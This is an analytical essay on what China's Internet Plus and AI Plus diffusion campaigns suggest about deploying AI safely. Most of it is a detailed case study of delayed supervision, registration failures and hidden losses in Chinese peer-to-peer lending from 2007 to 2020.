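# What State-Led Technology Diffusion Campaigns Teach About Deploying AI Safely

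## How state campaigns spread a technology

A technology diffusion campaign is a government drive to get people and firms to use a technology widely and fast, through targets, subsidies, pilots and political signals. China has run several. In July 2015 its cabinet, the State Council, launched Internet Plus to bring the internet into other sectors of the economy, from farming to finance. In August 2025 it set out AI Plus, which has the same aim for artificial intelligence.

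During Internet Plus, mobile payment, food delivery and ride-hailing became ordinary parts of Chinese life. Peer-to-peer (P2P) lending, in which individuals lend to other individuals or small firms through an online platform, also grew rapidly and then collapsed. A few platform companies came to dominate their markets, and the government eventually responded with a crackdown, a sudden switch from tolerance to severe enforcement across a whole sector. Whether this record holds a lesson for AI depends on how such campaigns work and whether Internet Plus contributed much to these problems.

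In a diffusion campaign, much of the technology already exists, and the government tries to change what its users do, whether they are hospitals, lenders, farms, city halls or noodle shops. When a government funds research instead, few people outside the laboratory notice if the work fails. When it builds a network or a power line, it can inspect the work before it opens. Both Chinese campaigns include research and infrastructure (faster broadband in 2015, AI chips and computing clusters in 2025), but mainly to support wider use. The focus on users matters for safety because they are numerous and varied, and they fall under dozens of different supervisors, who did not choose the timetable.

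### From a document in Beijing to a project in Nanjing

The campaign starts with a document, usually a set of guiding opinions, which gives direction to officials and firms but lacks the permanent, universal force of law. Officials obey it because of the chain of command behind it, as *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) explains. Below the central government are 31 provincial-level units, 333 prefectures (roughly, cities with their surrounding counties), 2,853 counties and some 40,000 townships, and the Communist Party's Organization Department manages appointments and promotions at every tier. Most central directives let localities decide whether and when to take part, but a mayor still has good reason to study what the centre wants.

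Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here*, calls the process "call-and-response". In the call, the leadership publishes a grand goal followed by a long, loose list of things to promote and encourage. The document mostly leaves open who does what, under which authority and with how much money, all of which an American statute would specify. Officials take it to mean that the leadership has made the technology a priority and will reward them for doing almost anything to advance it. The national AI plan of 2017 worked in the same way. Its headline goal was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. MacroPolo, a now-closed research outlet of the Paulson Institute, describes this goal as a signal to mayors and university presidents rather than a roadmap.

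Ministries respond with plans for their own sectors. Within weeks of the AI Plus opinions, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency that drafted them, brought out a plan for AI in energy together with the National Energy Administration. In a later plan for manufacturing, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated, officials undertook to put out 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 datasets and 500 typical uses. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools and accounts to which someone has given it access.)

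Local officials respond to a national plan with money and projects. Sheehan collected examples in 2018, the year after the national AI plan, none of which the central government had specifically ordered. A branch of Beijing's police spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software that tracks people through security cameras. An engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. An economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan for research to each firm that moved there.

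Private money then follows. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, describes a pattern in which the government signals demand, local governments and private capital fill in the gaps, many projects fail, some succeed, and the economy grows. Internet Plus could draw on a venture capital industry that was already creating an average of 238 new funds a year. Private investors clustered on the coast, and state-backed funds carried technology investment inland. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, though some of that money was probably moving before the national AI plan came out in July 2017. Investors still responded to policy in 2025. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Stocks Jump After China Issues Guideline*, AI shares jumped the day after the AI Plus opinions appeared, although several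 ended more than 5% down.

Many of the local projects are a waste individually, and Sheehan compares them to bridges to nowhere. The bet is that they will pay off in total if the technology has broad enough uses. This approach also depends on spare capital and investors who trust the government's lead, both of which were plentiful in 2015 but had run down by 2025. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP to a projected 19%, and investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from a peak of about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Many investors also felt burned by the erratic policymaking of 2018 to 2023, which included the platform crackdown, so the messy end of one campaign appears to have weakened investor support for the next. The government still renewed AI Plus in its annual work report in March 2026 and urged faster use of smart devices and agents, as Xinhua reported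 in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

### What officials gain by joining in

Officials respond to the call only if doing so helps their careers. Luo and colleagues tested this by gathering 3.7 million Chinese policy documents and government work reports and tracing 115,679 distinct policies through them from 2004 to 2020. They gave each prefectural leader an innovation score, for new policies that started locally and spread, and a compliance score, for early adoption of policies from the centre. They then compared the leaders who were promoted at the end of their terms with those who were not.

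Promotion incentives for local leaders in China changed around 2013, soon after Xi Jinping took power. Before then, a leader one standard deviation higher on innovation was 8.2% more likely to be promoted, and compliance made no difference. Afterwards, the effect of innovation fell to nothing, while a standard deviation of compliance was associated with a 7.8% higher chance of promotion. The shift holds after controlling for local economic growth, which also helps careers, and for age, education and rank. Prefectures' policies changed too. Top-down policies rose from about 30% of a typical prefecture's portfolio before 2013 to 42% by 2020, and the number of prefectures a typical central policy reached within three years nearly tripled from about ten. Local texts also came to resemble the central originals about twice as closely, even with slogans removed.

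Internet Plus reached local governments two years after their leaders' careers had begun to depend on adopting central policies early, which supports the idea that officials rush to adopt. It does not quite show that they neglect supervision, because the compliance index covers central policies of every kind, and a mayor who eagerly carried out a central inspection drive would presumably score too. Officials have an incentive to do whatever Beijing is currently stressing, which during a campaign is adoption. When Beijing's emphasis shifts to enforcement, the same incentive should lead officials to enforce just as eagerly, which may partly explain why crackdowns in China come so fast.

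Localities also copy one another. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used large language models to sort some 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and found about 770,000 industrial policies, which favour or restrain particular industries. City governments tend to pick the same industries as their province and the central government, usually in the same year. They follow more closely in provinces with many cities, where more officials compete for the same promotions, and less closely where the city is rich or its leader has personal ties to officials higher up. Within provinces, cities' choices of industry have grown more alike.

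Fang and colleagues studied how well industrial policies work when cities copy them, ranking cities by how early each began to support a given industry. Firms in the pioneer cities saw higher revenue and profit, but in the cities that came late, the gains were smaller or negative. The latecomers were less likely to choose industries in which they were already strong. They relied on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land, while pioneers made more use of research support and industrial clusters. The economists offer two explanations for the weaker results, that too many firms crowd into the same business and that latecomers copy badly.

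Fang and colleagues' findings on restrictive policies are closer to the question of safety. In the years just before an industry faced restrictions, it drew more subsidies and found it easier to borrow. The economists read this as officials reining in sectors that earlier support had overheated. The number of new firms fell about two years after the restrictions. This cycle of push and restraint concerns excess capacity, not danger to the public, and the economists stress that their facts are descriptive and do not establish cause. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, see a similar swing between control and growth in Chinese AI policy since 2017, and link it to the leadership's confidence in China's technology and economy.

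### The two central texts

The State Council published guiding opinions on Internet Plus on 1 July 2015 (State Council, 2015) and opinions on AI Plus on 26 August 2025 (State Council, 2025). Both use the same formula of a technology plus a sector. AI was the last item on the list in the 2015 document.

| | Internet Plus (2015) | AI Plus (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | Entrepreneurship and innovation; manufacturing; agriculture; energy; inclusive finance; public services; logistics; e-commerce; transport; green ecology; artificial intelligence | Science and technology; industry; consumption; people's livelihoods; governance; global cooperation |
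| Goals | By 2018, internet-based business as a driver of growth; by 2025, a largely complete "Internet Plus" economy. No percentages | Over 70% penetration of new-generation smart devices, agents and other applications by 2027, and over 90% by 2030; a "smart society" by 2035 |
| Responsibility | Named ministries for each area; a joint conference of ministries, led by the NDRC | Overall coordination by the NDRC; no ministries named area by area |

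Inclusive finance means financial services for people and small firms that banks tend to neglect. In 2015 the State Council wanted internet finance to develop rapidly by 2018 and hoped to foster a group of influential firms in the field. It supported online lending within the law and proposed trials of crowdfunding for company shares. In the same document, it called for better supervision of internet finance, protection for investors, and measures to stop risks from spreading beyond the sector. It named seven responsible agencies, listing the central bank first. Online lenders were already in business, but the State Council did not specify which agency would license or inspect them, or by what date.

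The State Council's broader promise was to loosen market entry for products that combined the internet with another industry. Each sector would have a negative list of restricted activities, and anyone could enter the rest. Officials would cut checks before entry as far as they could and strengthen supervision "during and after". This is a coherent way to regulate if a supervisor with staff and legal powers is ready when the firms arrive. Without one, the policy becomes deployment-first, which means putting a technology into wide use before its rules and supervisors are in place.

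Beijing had thought about the dangers. In the 2015 text, the State Council promised strict action against monopolies in the information sector, five years before the platform crackdown began, and laws on cybersecurity, e-commerce and personal information. It also ordered localities to stop "blind construction and duplicate investment", but that order had little visible effect, judging by the growing similarity of city policies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that planners writing the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 were again trying to stop local officials from wasting capital, this time on ill-considered data centres.

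The AI Plus text also contains cautions, most of them in the last of its fourteen points. There the State Council calls for protection against the opacity of AI models, their fabrications ("hallucinations") and their biases. It also calls for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for an "inclusive and prudent" approach that varies with the level of risk. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, so parts of the passage cover both accidents and attacks. In the thirteenth point, the State Council promises further work on AI law and a better system for assessing AI services and registering them with regulators. In the tenth, it asks officials to improve arrangements for trial and error and for tolerating faults, which probably matters a good deal to a cautious mayor. Sheehan describes this side of the document as "policy as permission", meaning that officials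 get some political cover for experiments that fail.

The 2015 text gave no numbers for adoption or supervision, so its targets show no tilt towards adoption. Any tilt came from the careers of the people who carried it out. The 2025 text itself favours adoption, giving it two percentages and two dates, while the passages on safety have no number, date or named agency. The ministries could still supply these in their own rules, and China already had binding rules for some AI services before AI Plus began.

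### Seventy per cent of what?

A penetration rate is the share of a group of users, firms or devices that uses a technology. Calculating one requires a definition of the group and of what counts as use, and the AI Plus text provides neither.

Part of the confusion comes from translation. Georgetown's English version has a "penetration rate" for 2027 and an "adoption rate" for 2030, as if these were separate measures. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses one term, 普及率, for both years and applies it to an open-ended list of smart devices, agents "and other applications". It doesn't specify what the rate is a percentage of, so readers have interpreted it differently. The newsletter Geopolitechs took the 2027 figure to mean over 70% of people in China. Singer took the 2030 figure to mean AI applications across 90% of wide parts of the economy. Beijing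 Review's editorial *China's AI blueprint* (2025) turned the target into a rate for "AI technology" in general. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with backgrounds in law or policy, whether the figure covers the six areas or the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text is unclear. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, found no official guidance on how to measure the rate.

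The choice of base can greatly change the penetration rate. In a hypothetical town with 100 firms and 10,000 workers, the ten largest firms employ 8,000 people. Only those ten firms buy an AI agent, and one in ten of their workers uses it. Penetration is 10% if we count firms, 80% if we count workers whose employer has an agent, and 8% if we count workers who use one. By the second measure, the town has already passed the 2027 target.

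Devices make the target even harder to interpret. The State Council counts connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables among its new-generation devices. Replacement sales alone could raise the share, whether or not owners ever open the AI features. The target also adds agents to the same total, though an agent that pays a company's invoices raises quite different questions. The nearest official figure, from the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), is about 250 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, roughly 18% of the population. Because it counts people, it cannot serve as a baseline for a target on devices and agents.

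Sheehan concludes that targets of this kind are gestures that matter for the signal they send. This is plausible, and a vague signal may well be more effective, since every official can find some way to contribute. But the vagueness makes supervision harder. If nobody knows how many clinics or lenders rely on an agent, nobody knows how many would fail together if it went wrong. Lower-level officials, who need something to report to their superiors, are likely to count agents launched, such as 1,000, because launches are easier to count than agents that someone has checked.

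### The argument in six premises

The case against running an AI campaign the way China ran Internet Plus is that the government should expect hidden losses followed by a harsh and clumsy correction. This argument depends on all six premises below. The first four describe a sequence of events, and they could all be true of Internet Plus even if the campaign was not to blame.

1. **Campaigns reward adoption more than supervision.** The promotion data support half of this, since they show a reward for taking up central policies early. The premise would fail if the centre graded officials on supervision with the same energy.

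2. **Oversight therefore lags.** Oversight lag is the time between a product's wide use and the point at which a named authority can enforce rules on it. The weak word is "therefore". Supervisors may be late simply because a product is new, campaign or no campaign.

3. **Risk builds up unseen.** Accumulated risk consists of possible losses that grow with use and stay unseen until many of them fall due together. A payment app that crashes annoys its users at once, and somebody fixes it. A bad loan can look sound for a year or more. The premise holds only for harms of the slow, quiet sort, so it matters a great deal which sort AI produces.

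4. **Correction comes late and abruptly.** By the time regulators act, the sector is large and many people depend on it. A gradual tightening would count against this premise, as would early action that went unnoticed because it worked.

5. **The campaign, and not something else, is a cause.** Online lending in China began years before Internet Plus, and cheap capital and small firms' hunger for credit could have fed the boom without any help from the State Council. Sheehan, who watched the campaign up close and believes that it had a real effect, also suspects that the technology boom was as much a product of China's wider economic boom as a driver of it.

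6. **AI campaigns are alike in the respects that matter.** A restaurant could join a delivery platform in an afternoon, whereas fitting a language model into a hospital's or a factory's work takes months or years. Slower uptake would give supervisors time that they did not have after 2015. On the other hand, an internet platform mostly connected people who then made their own decisions, and an AI agent may make the decision itself.

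## Oversight lag in peer-to-peer lending, 2007 to 2020

Peer-to-peer lending is the main test of the premise that oversight lags during a campaign. A P2P platform listed loan requests on its website, let savers fund them and charged a fee for the match. Savers lent through the platforms for the higher returns. More than 60% of Chinese platforms offered between 12% and 24% a year while commercial banks paid 3.3%, according to Chen, Kavuri and Milne (2021), in *PS14 Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending*. Small firms borrowed there because state-owned banks preferred to lend to state enterprises and large private companies. The first platforms opened in 2006 or 2007, depending on the account, and regulators closed the last ones in November 2020. No agency was responsible for supervising them until July 2015.

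Much of the inside view of the industry comes from *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with fintech executives, lawyers, trade-body officials and people with regulatory experience in several Chinese cities between April 2017 and December 2018. The legal scholar Ding Chen worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. New rules were putting pressure on the industry during the interviews, and the executives had reason to blame the regulator.

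### The four stages of a lag

Oversight lag is the wait for enforceable rules once a product is in wide use. Dividing it into four stages and dating the end of each helps show where the delay built up. The stages end when officials see the problem, when they give an agency responsibility for it, when that agency has binding rules, and when it has the staff and procedures to apply them.

| Stage | It ends when | Chinese P2P lending |
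|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Officials know that many people use the product and that it can hurt them | 2013–14, with little grasp of how platforms worked |
| Naming | One agency has responsibility for the product | July 2015 |
| Rule-writing | Binding rules are in force | August 2016 |
| Enforcing | The agency can check firms against the rules and remove those that fail | Crackdown campaigns from April 2016; a detailed national checklist in August 2018 |

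Oversight of peer-to-peer lending lagged even though Chinese law already prohibited unlicensed deposit-taking and fraudulent fundraising. Many platforms did both. Editors at the business magazine Caixin wrote in December 2020, in a piece that Chen, Deakin and colleagues cite, that this had been well known between 2012 and 2015. The police could arrest fraudsters after a platform collapsed, but no agency was responsible for checking platforms before then. Some accounts therefore call the sector completely unregulated, while Caixin's editors insist that the law covered it all along.

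Badly designed rules are a separate problem from late ones. A government can name a supervisor early, write rules promptly and enforce them energetically, and still get their content wrong. Starting sooner, with people ready to do the work, fixes lateness, but it only spreads the damage from a bad rule faster. Oversight of P2P lending was both late and badly designed, and the bad design added to the delay. Firms could not get through the registration system, which kept the enforcement stage from ending.

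### Eight years without a supervisor

The early industry was tiny. Wangdai Zhijia, a private website that tracked online lending, counted 50 platforms in 2011, 200 in 2012 and 800 in 2013. The number of investors rose from 250,000 in 2013 to 5.9 million in 2015. Founders needed no financial licence and usually registered their companies as consultancies. In mid-2014 the average platform had registered capital of only 23.7 million yuan ($3.8 million).

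Chen, Kavuri and Milne give two likely reasons why officials left the platforms alone. Until 2011 the industry was too small to bother with. After that, they argue, inaction was probably a choice. A crisis in informal lending had hit the city of Wenzhou in 2011, and small firms across the country, which accounted for 70% of jobs, were short of credit. P2P lending offered them money at no cost to the state. Officials also saw that the sector was tiny compared with the banks and believed they could close it in the worst case. The researchers infer this reasoning mostly from what the government did, but a fintech executive in Beijing gave Chen, Deakin and colleagues much the same account. The executive said the government had kept intervention to a minimum to encourage growth and was still unwilling to act after the first defaults.

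Officials must have known at least something about the problems in peer-to-peer lending. Xu, Taylor and Ren report in *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole* that in 2013 the State Council made "the development and regulation of Internet finance" a research topic and put the central bank in charge of it. That August, the State Council also urged more innovation in internet finance in two policy documents, though trouble was already visible. Xu and colleagues count 92 problem platforms in 2013 and 275 in 2014, meaning platforms whose operators ran off, committed fraud, lost contact with customers or could not pay withdrawals. The operators of one platform, Hengjin Lending, ran off within a day of opening its website.

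A regulator can know that platforms are failing without knowing what they do with the money. In December 2018 an official at a loan registration bureau in Wenzhou told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) had known little about what P2P firms were doing and could not easily regulate them. This is one local official's recollection, three years later, of an agency in another city. But it is consistent with the lack of a government register of platforms. Anyone who wanted to know how many existed had to rely on a private website.

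Platforms were supposed only to introduce lenders to borrowers, but many lent first and found savers afterwards, or promised to repay savers whatever happened. One executive in Shenzhen described a well-known company with more than 10,000 employees selling on the street. It bundled loans to borrowers at 30% a year into investment products, sold these to savers at 10%, and kept the difference to cover the risk. This was close to banking, which an official who saw only a matching website would have missed.

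Equity crowdfunding, in which start-ups sell shares online, suggests how much a named supervisor can matter. P2P lending had none, but the China Securities Regulatory Commission was already responsible for public share offerings. In 2013 a start-up called Makev sold shares along with membership cards on Taobao, an online marketplace, and more than 1,000 people took part. The Commission stopped the sale as illegal. It was lenient, according to Xu and colleagues, telling the founder not to do it again, to protect the existing shareholders and to report regularly.

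### A supervisor in 2015, binding rules in 2016

On 18 July 2015, seventeen days after the launch of Internet Plus, the central bank and nine other agencies issued guiding opinions on internet finance with the State Council's approval. The opinions divided the field among existing regulators, with online payment going to the central bank, crowdfunding and fund sales to the securities regulator, insurance to the insurance regulator, and P2P lending to the CBRC. Naming a regulator for P2P lending had taken about two years from the first clear signs of trouble.

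The ten agencies gave as much space to growth as to control in their opinions. They supported internet companies in setting up lending platforms within the law, asked banks to help young firms in the sector and encouraged provincial governments to give more policy support. They called for "moderately loose" regulation that left room for innovation. There were tax breaks too, though Norton Rose Fulbright, an international law firm, expected only small or innovative firms to benefit. A provincial official whose promotion depended on following Beijing could find far more ways in the opinions to support the industry than to police it.

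The opinions also briefly set out what a platform should do. It should provide information and match borrowers with lenders, without "credit enhancement" (promising to cover bad loans) or illegal fundraising, and should normally keep customers' money in a bank. Nearly all the later rules elaborate on these requirements. But the opinions carried no penalties of their own and left the details to each regulator. Xu and colleagues argue that this left firms a grey area to exploit.

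By October 2015 the central bank and the securities and insurance regulators had all issued further rules for their parts of internet finance, as China Policy's *fair weather state support for internet finance* noted at the time. The CBRC, which was responsible for the failing peer-to-peer sector, did not publish a draft until 28 December. Earlier that month Ezubao, one of the best-known platforms, had collapsed and turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. Chen, Deakin and colleagues treat the new rules as a response to that collapse, though the CBRC had been responsible for the sector since July and was probably already drafting them.

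In April 2016, before the rules were final, the State Council convened 14 ministries and commissions by video link and launched a year-long "special rectification" campaign across internet finance. It sent the campaign plans to government departments that month but did not publish them until 13 October. Until then, the targeted firms could read the plans only in unconfirmed versions, which the Chinese law firm Han Kun observed circulating in the market.

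The binding rules surprised the industry in August 2016, as it had expected them only after the campaign ended, around February 2017, according to Han Kun's *监管突袭，网贷监管细则一篇通* (2016). The China Banking Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Business Activities of Peer-to-peer Lending* (2016), issued with three other ministries and agencies, defined a platform as an information intermediary that does not bear the risk of default. A platform could not take in or pool lenders' money, guarantee principal or interest, split long loans into short ones, sell other financial products, promote its loans in physical shops or, with narrow exceptions, lend.

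The Interim Measures also capped loans to keep platforms' lending small and widely spread. A person could owe at most 200,000 yuan on one platform and 1 million yuan across all platforms. For a company, the limits were 1 million and 5 million yuan. One executive called the caps "devastating" for platforms that lent to property developers, and questioned whether the same limit made sense in a rich coastal city and in Inner Mongolia. Han Kun raised the more basic difficulty that a platform could not easily check a borrower's total debt without a shared database.

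Several authorities split the supervision of platforms. The CBRC wrote the rules and oversaw how platforms behaved, while provincial governments registered platforms and supervised them as institutions. The industry ministry handled telecoms licences, the police handled internet security and financial crime, and the Cyberspace Administration handled online information. Platforms had twelve months to comply.

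### Why platforms could not register

Registration was supposed to give the state its first list of platforms. Under the Interim Measures, a new platform files its papers with the provincial finance authority within ten working days of getting a business licence. The authority must accept complete papers, but acceptance does not certify that the firm is sound. The platform must then get a telecoms licence before it may operate. But the CBRC left the detailed procedure to later rules and, as Han Kun pointed out, did not give existing platforms, which already had customers, a deadline for filing.

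Cities added to the national registration procedure, which required officials to check only that a firm's papers were complete. Shenzhen's draft rules also required district governments to review the substance of each application, which meant judging the firm itself. The rules gave roles to six other bodies as well, namely the city's finance office, the local branch of the banking regulator, the market supervisor, the police, the telecoms administration and the internet information office. The total is consistent with the complaint of a Shenzhen lawyer, who told Chen, Deakin and colleagues in January 2018 that registration appeared to need approval from "seven different government departments".

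The hardest condition for platforms to meet was placing customers' money with a custodian bank so that an operator could not spend it or run away with it, a sensible protection given the industry's record. In February 2017 the CBRC limited the role to commercial banks, excluding credit cooperatives, according to Han Kun's guide to the custody rules. Shenzhen also required the bank to have a subsidiary in the city, which in practice meant a big bank. The big banks did not want the business. One group of executives said small banks had charged between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan a year to hold the funds, while the big ones charged between 1 and 2 million. According to the lawyer, some platforms that tried to meet the criteria could not find a bank that would take their deposits.

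Other conditions had little to do with whether a platform would repay its customers. Shenzhen wanted more than 20% of staff to work in IT, yet the national rules set no minimum capital, which a second lawyer complained made it hard to filter out badly run firms. The twelve-month period began in August 2016, but the custody rules came out with only six months left, and the CBRC issued its disclosure rules in August 2017, just as the period ended. The requirements kept changing, and Chen, Deakin and colleagues conclude that platforms could not in practice register.

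In April 2019 someone leaked a new pilot scheme to the media. National platforms would need paid-up capital of 500 million yuan, about 21 times the average platform's registered capital in 2014, and regional ones would need 50 million. National platforms would also hold reserves equal to 3% of their lending and set aside 6% of each loan against losses. Capital requirements like these could have stopped weak firms from opening in 2013, but by 2019 most platforms could meet them only by finding a rich new owner. Regulators revised the draft several times and never officially published it.

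By 2018, several interviewees doubted that officials wanted any firm to register. Others thought the aim was to drive out the bad firms, and expected about a hundred survivors to serve the whole country. The CBRC's separate rules on custody, registration and disclosure would seem a wasted effort if it already meant to abolish the industry in 2016, so its aim probably changed later. By late 2019, an official responsible for inclusive finance at the regulator was saying openly that the "main goal is winding down".

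### From 108 questions to closure

In August 2018, after a wave of platform failures that summer, the working group on online lending risk and the banking regulator (by then merged with its insurance counterpart) issued a checklist of 108 questions for local regulators to put to each platform. Three years after the CBRC became responsible for supervising the industry, officials were still asking platforms whether they were really intermediaries. The questions focused on whether platforms pooled funds, guaranteed returns or sold investment products. The CBRC had banned all three practices in binding rules in 2016, and the ten agencies had spoken against guarantees in 2015.

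Xu and colleagues report that by the end of 2016 the police had investigated more than 1,400 internet finance cases and penalised over 4,800 people. They compare this enforcement, which came in waves and targeted firms that had already broken the law, to a game of whack-a-mole. Lending continued to grow through the first year of the campaign and peaked at 2.8 trillion yuan ($415 billion) in 2017, the year after the binding rules took effect.

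The closure took about two years. When local governments inspected platforms on site, they found very poor assets and misconduct. Hunan, Shandong, Henan and Chongqing banned the business outright, although they had few platforms. Regulators encouraged platforms elsewhere to leave the business or become licensed microlenders, which lend their own money, but Caixin reported in April 2020 that no former platform had obtained a microlending licence unless it or a related company already held one. Lending fell to 965 billion yuan in 2019. Three platforms were left in early November 2020, and none by the end of the month.

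The number of platforms at the start of the crackdown depends on what one counts. Caixin's *Fintech Focus* (2018), using Wangdai Zhijia's data, gives 3,383 platforms in operation at the peak in January 2016 and 1,883 at the end of March 2018. Chen, Kavuri and Milne, using the same website, report 2,595 for 2015 and warn that no definitive count exists. Chen, Deakin and colleagues report a peak of over 3,000 in 2011, which is inconsistent with the 50 that Wangdai Zhijia counted that year. Figures above 5,000 are usually cumulative totals of every platform that ever failed or got into difficulty. Each figure may be accurate for what it counts, but subtracting one from another is not a reliable way to work out how many platforms a given rule closed.

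*Monitoring Fintech Firms* offers better evidence on whether supervision made a difference. It compares platforms by their driving distance from the local regulator's office, on the reasoning that officials visit nearby firms more often. A platform 10% farther away was 10.2% more likely to collapse. Dishonest operators might choose remote premises, which would produce the same pattern even if supervision had no effect. The paper therefore also uses two outside shocks, comparing the change in collapses among affected platforms with the change among the rest. Because the basic national rules were the same at any distance, the result is about enforcement, and suggests that it could prevent some collapses.

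### Measuring the lag

The lag ended in August 2016 if authority on paper is enough, or in August 2018 if oversight requires a systematic check. Its start is harder to date. Counting from the first platform gives a lag of nine years or more, but for several of those years there was almost nothing to supervise. Counting from 2015, when nearly 6 million people had invested, gives about a year until the binding rules, but this understates the lag because hundreds of platforms had already failed by then.

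The lag is probably best measured from 2013, by which time China had the largest P2P market in the world and the State Council had internet finance on its research list. From then, it took about three years to get binding rules and about five to get the checklist. Naming a supervisor took two of those years, writing the rules took one, and trying to enforce them took two more. The shortest stage was therefore rule-writing, which is what people usually mean when they complain that regulation is slow.

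Much of the delay also came before Internet Plus. The naming stage ended within three weeks of the campaign's launch, so the campaign cannot explain why the CBRC was assigned oversight so late. If the campaign added to the lag at all, it did so in the later stages.

### What the shutdown cost borrowers

Liu, Li and Zheng (2024), in *Consequences of China's 2018 Online Lending Regulation and the Promise of PolicyTech*, studied the collapse's effects on borrowers, while most accounts focus on savers who lost money. They used data on individuals' credit applications to estimate how the closures affected people's credit scores and the kinds of lender they turned to. They conclude that the shutdown held back borrowers' economic prospects, especially for people who were already disadvantaged or poorly served by lenders, a group that inclusive finance was supposed to help.

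Neither outcome is measured in money, so nobody can weigh the harm directly against the losses that the shutdown may have prevented. A lower credit score is also an ambiguous sign of harm. Chen, Deakin and colleagues heard of borrowers who took loans from one platform to repay another. Such a borrower defaults when the platforms close, and their score drops, but they could not have repaid the debt even before the closures. The researchers also suspect that some borrowers stopped paying because they hoped a struggling platform could not sue them. In those cases, the regulation changed borrowers' behaviour as well as cutting off credit.

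Liu and colleagues make the change in official policy sound too abrupt when they describe an unexpected switch in 2018 from "all-in" to "all-shutdown". The rectification campaign was in its third year by then. Chen, Deakin and colleagues report that almost everyone they interviewed in 2017 predicted that the rules would shrink the industry, and they date the central government's crackdown to late 2019. The switch may well have been sudden for borrowers, though. A shopkeeper who relied on a platform for working capital had no reason to follow the CBRC's guidelines on custody, and would have learned of the change when the website stopped lending.

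As an alternative, Liu and colleagues propose using AI to predict each borrower's financial risk and restricting only some borrowers' access to P2P loans. They find that this could contain credit risk while protecting borrowers' prospects overall. It is a plausible answer to borrowers taking on too much debt, but it would have done little about operators who stole from savers. Scoring borrowers doesn't help when the operator has invented them, as Ezubao did. The approach also needs reliable data on individual borrowers, and in 2016 platforms had no shared database showing what one person owed in total, so a regulator could have used such a tool only if the earlier stages had gone better.

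Online lending continued after P2P lending ended. Some former platforms became licensed microlenders, and others now find borrowers for banks and other licensed lenders. Since late 2025, regulators have capped borrowing costs in online lending, tightened oversight of banks' partnerships with lending platforms, and restricted platforms' access to credit reporting and payment services. According to Caixin's *China's Online Lending Crackdown Accelerates Industry Shakeout* (2026), the online lending market is worth trillions of yuan and has been unevenly regulated.

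## How hidden losses built up on the lending platforms

Late supervision does the most damage when losses can grow unnoticed. Losses on China's peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms grew this way for years because many platforms kept paying savers after the loans they had funded failed.

This accumulated risk differs from systemic risk, which is the risk that one failure spreads and disrupts a whole system. Either can exist without the other. A swindler who takes savings from a thousand households and pays the early ones with the later ones' money adds to a hidden loss every month. When the scheme fails, the households suffer, but the damage stops there unless others depended on them. A bank with no hidden losses can still spread trouble. Chen, Deakin and colleagues describe how a rumour alone can make depositors withdraw their money. The bank then has to sell its loans quickly, which lowers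 the price of similar assets elsewhere, and other banks stop lending to any bank that looks weak. Governments insure deposits and central banks lend in emergencies to stop this, but P2P savers had neither protection.

### Why a guarantee hides defaults

On a platform that only matches savers with borrowers, each saver holds a claim on a particular borrower, so a default shows up as a missing payment in the saver's own account. Savers also can't demand their money back before the loan is due. A run, in which savers rush to withdraw before others do, should therefore be impossible, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out in Caixin's *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn’t Be Possible* (2018). A platform that earns a fee on every loan and bears none of the losses still has a reason to arrange bad loans, but savers find out fairly quickly.

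Most Chinese platforms took on the losses from defaults themselves. Under a principal guarantee, the platform repays the saver when the borrower doesn't, then tries to collect the debt. If the platform pools money, each saver owns a share of a fund instead of a particular loan, and the platform can pay departing savers with new savers' money. If it lends first and resells the loans, savers have contracts only with the platform and often don't know who borrowed their money. In each case the platform bears the loss on its own books, which savers can't see.

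On the lending platform Renrendai, savers funded every loan directly in 2010, but by early 2017 more than 98% of its loans went into portfolios, according to *The value of financial intermediation*, a study of its transactions. Savers who wanted to leave could sell their loans to other users, so leaving depended on finding a buyer.

A guarantee can be sensible. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2021) note in *Government Affiliation and Peer-To-Peer Lending Platforms in China* that a platform that bears the losses has good reason to screen borrowers and ask for collateral. Banks make much the same promise, but they hold capital against it and have supervisors. Many platforms relied on outside guarantors instead, and 78 of the 100 largest used credit guarantee companies. Many of those companies were themselves exposed to the defaults and shut down. Chorzempa once visited a platform that shared offices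 with its supposedly independent guarantor, and the local government owned the offices.

Competition pushed platforms towards guarantees. *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China* (Gu, Gui and Huang, 2021) models a market in which platforms compete for a fixed pool of savings and a regulator can inspect only some of them. A platform that only matches savers with borrowers earns a small, safe fee. A platform that guarantees repayment invests the money and keeps what is left after repaying savers if the regulator inspects it, but runs off with everything if it escapes inspection. When there are few platforms, inspection is likely and matching is more profitable. Each new platform lowers the chance of inspection, and past a certain number every platform switches to guarantees. The switch comes sooner if savers believe that guarantees always hold.

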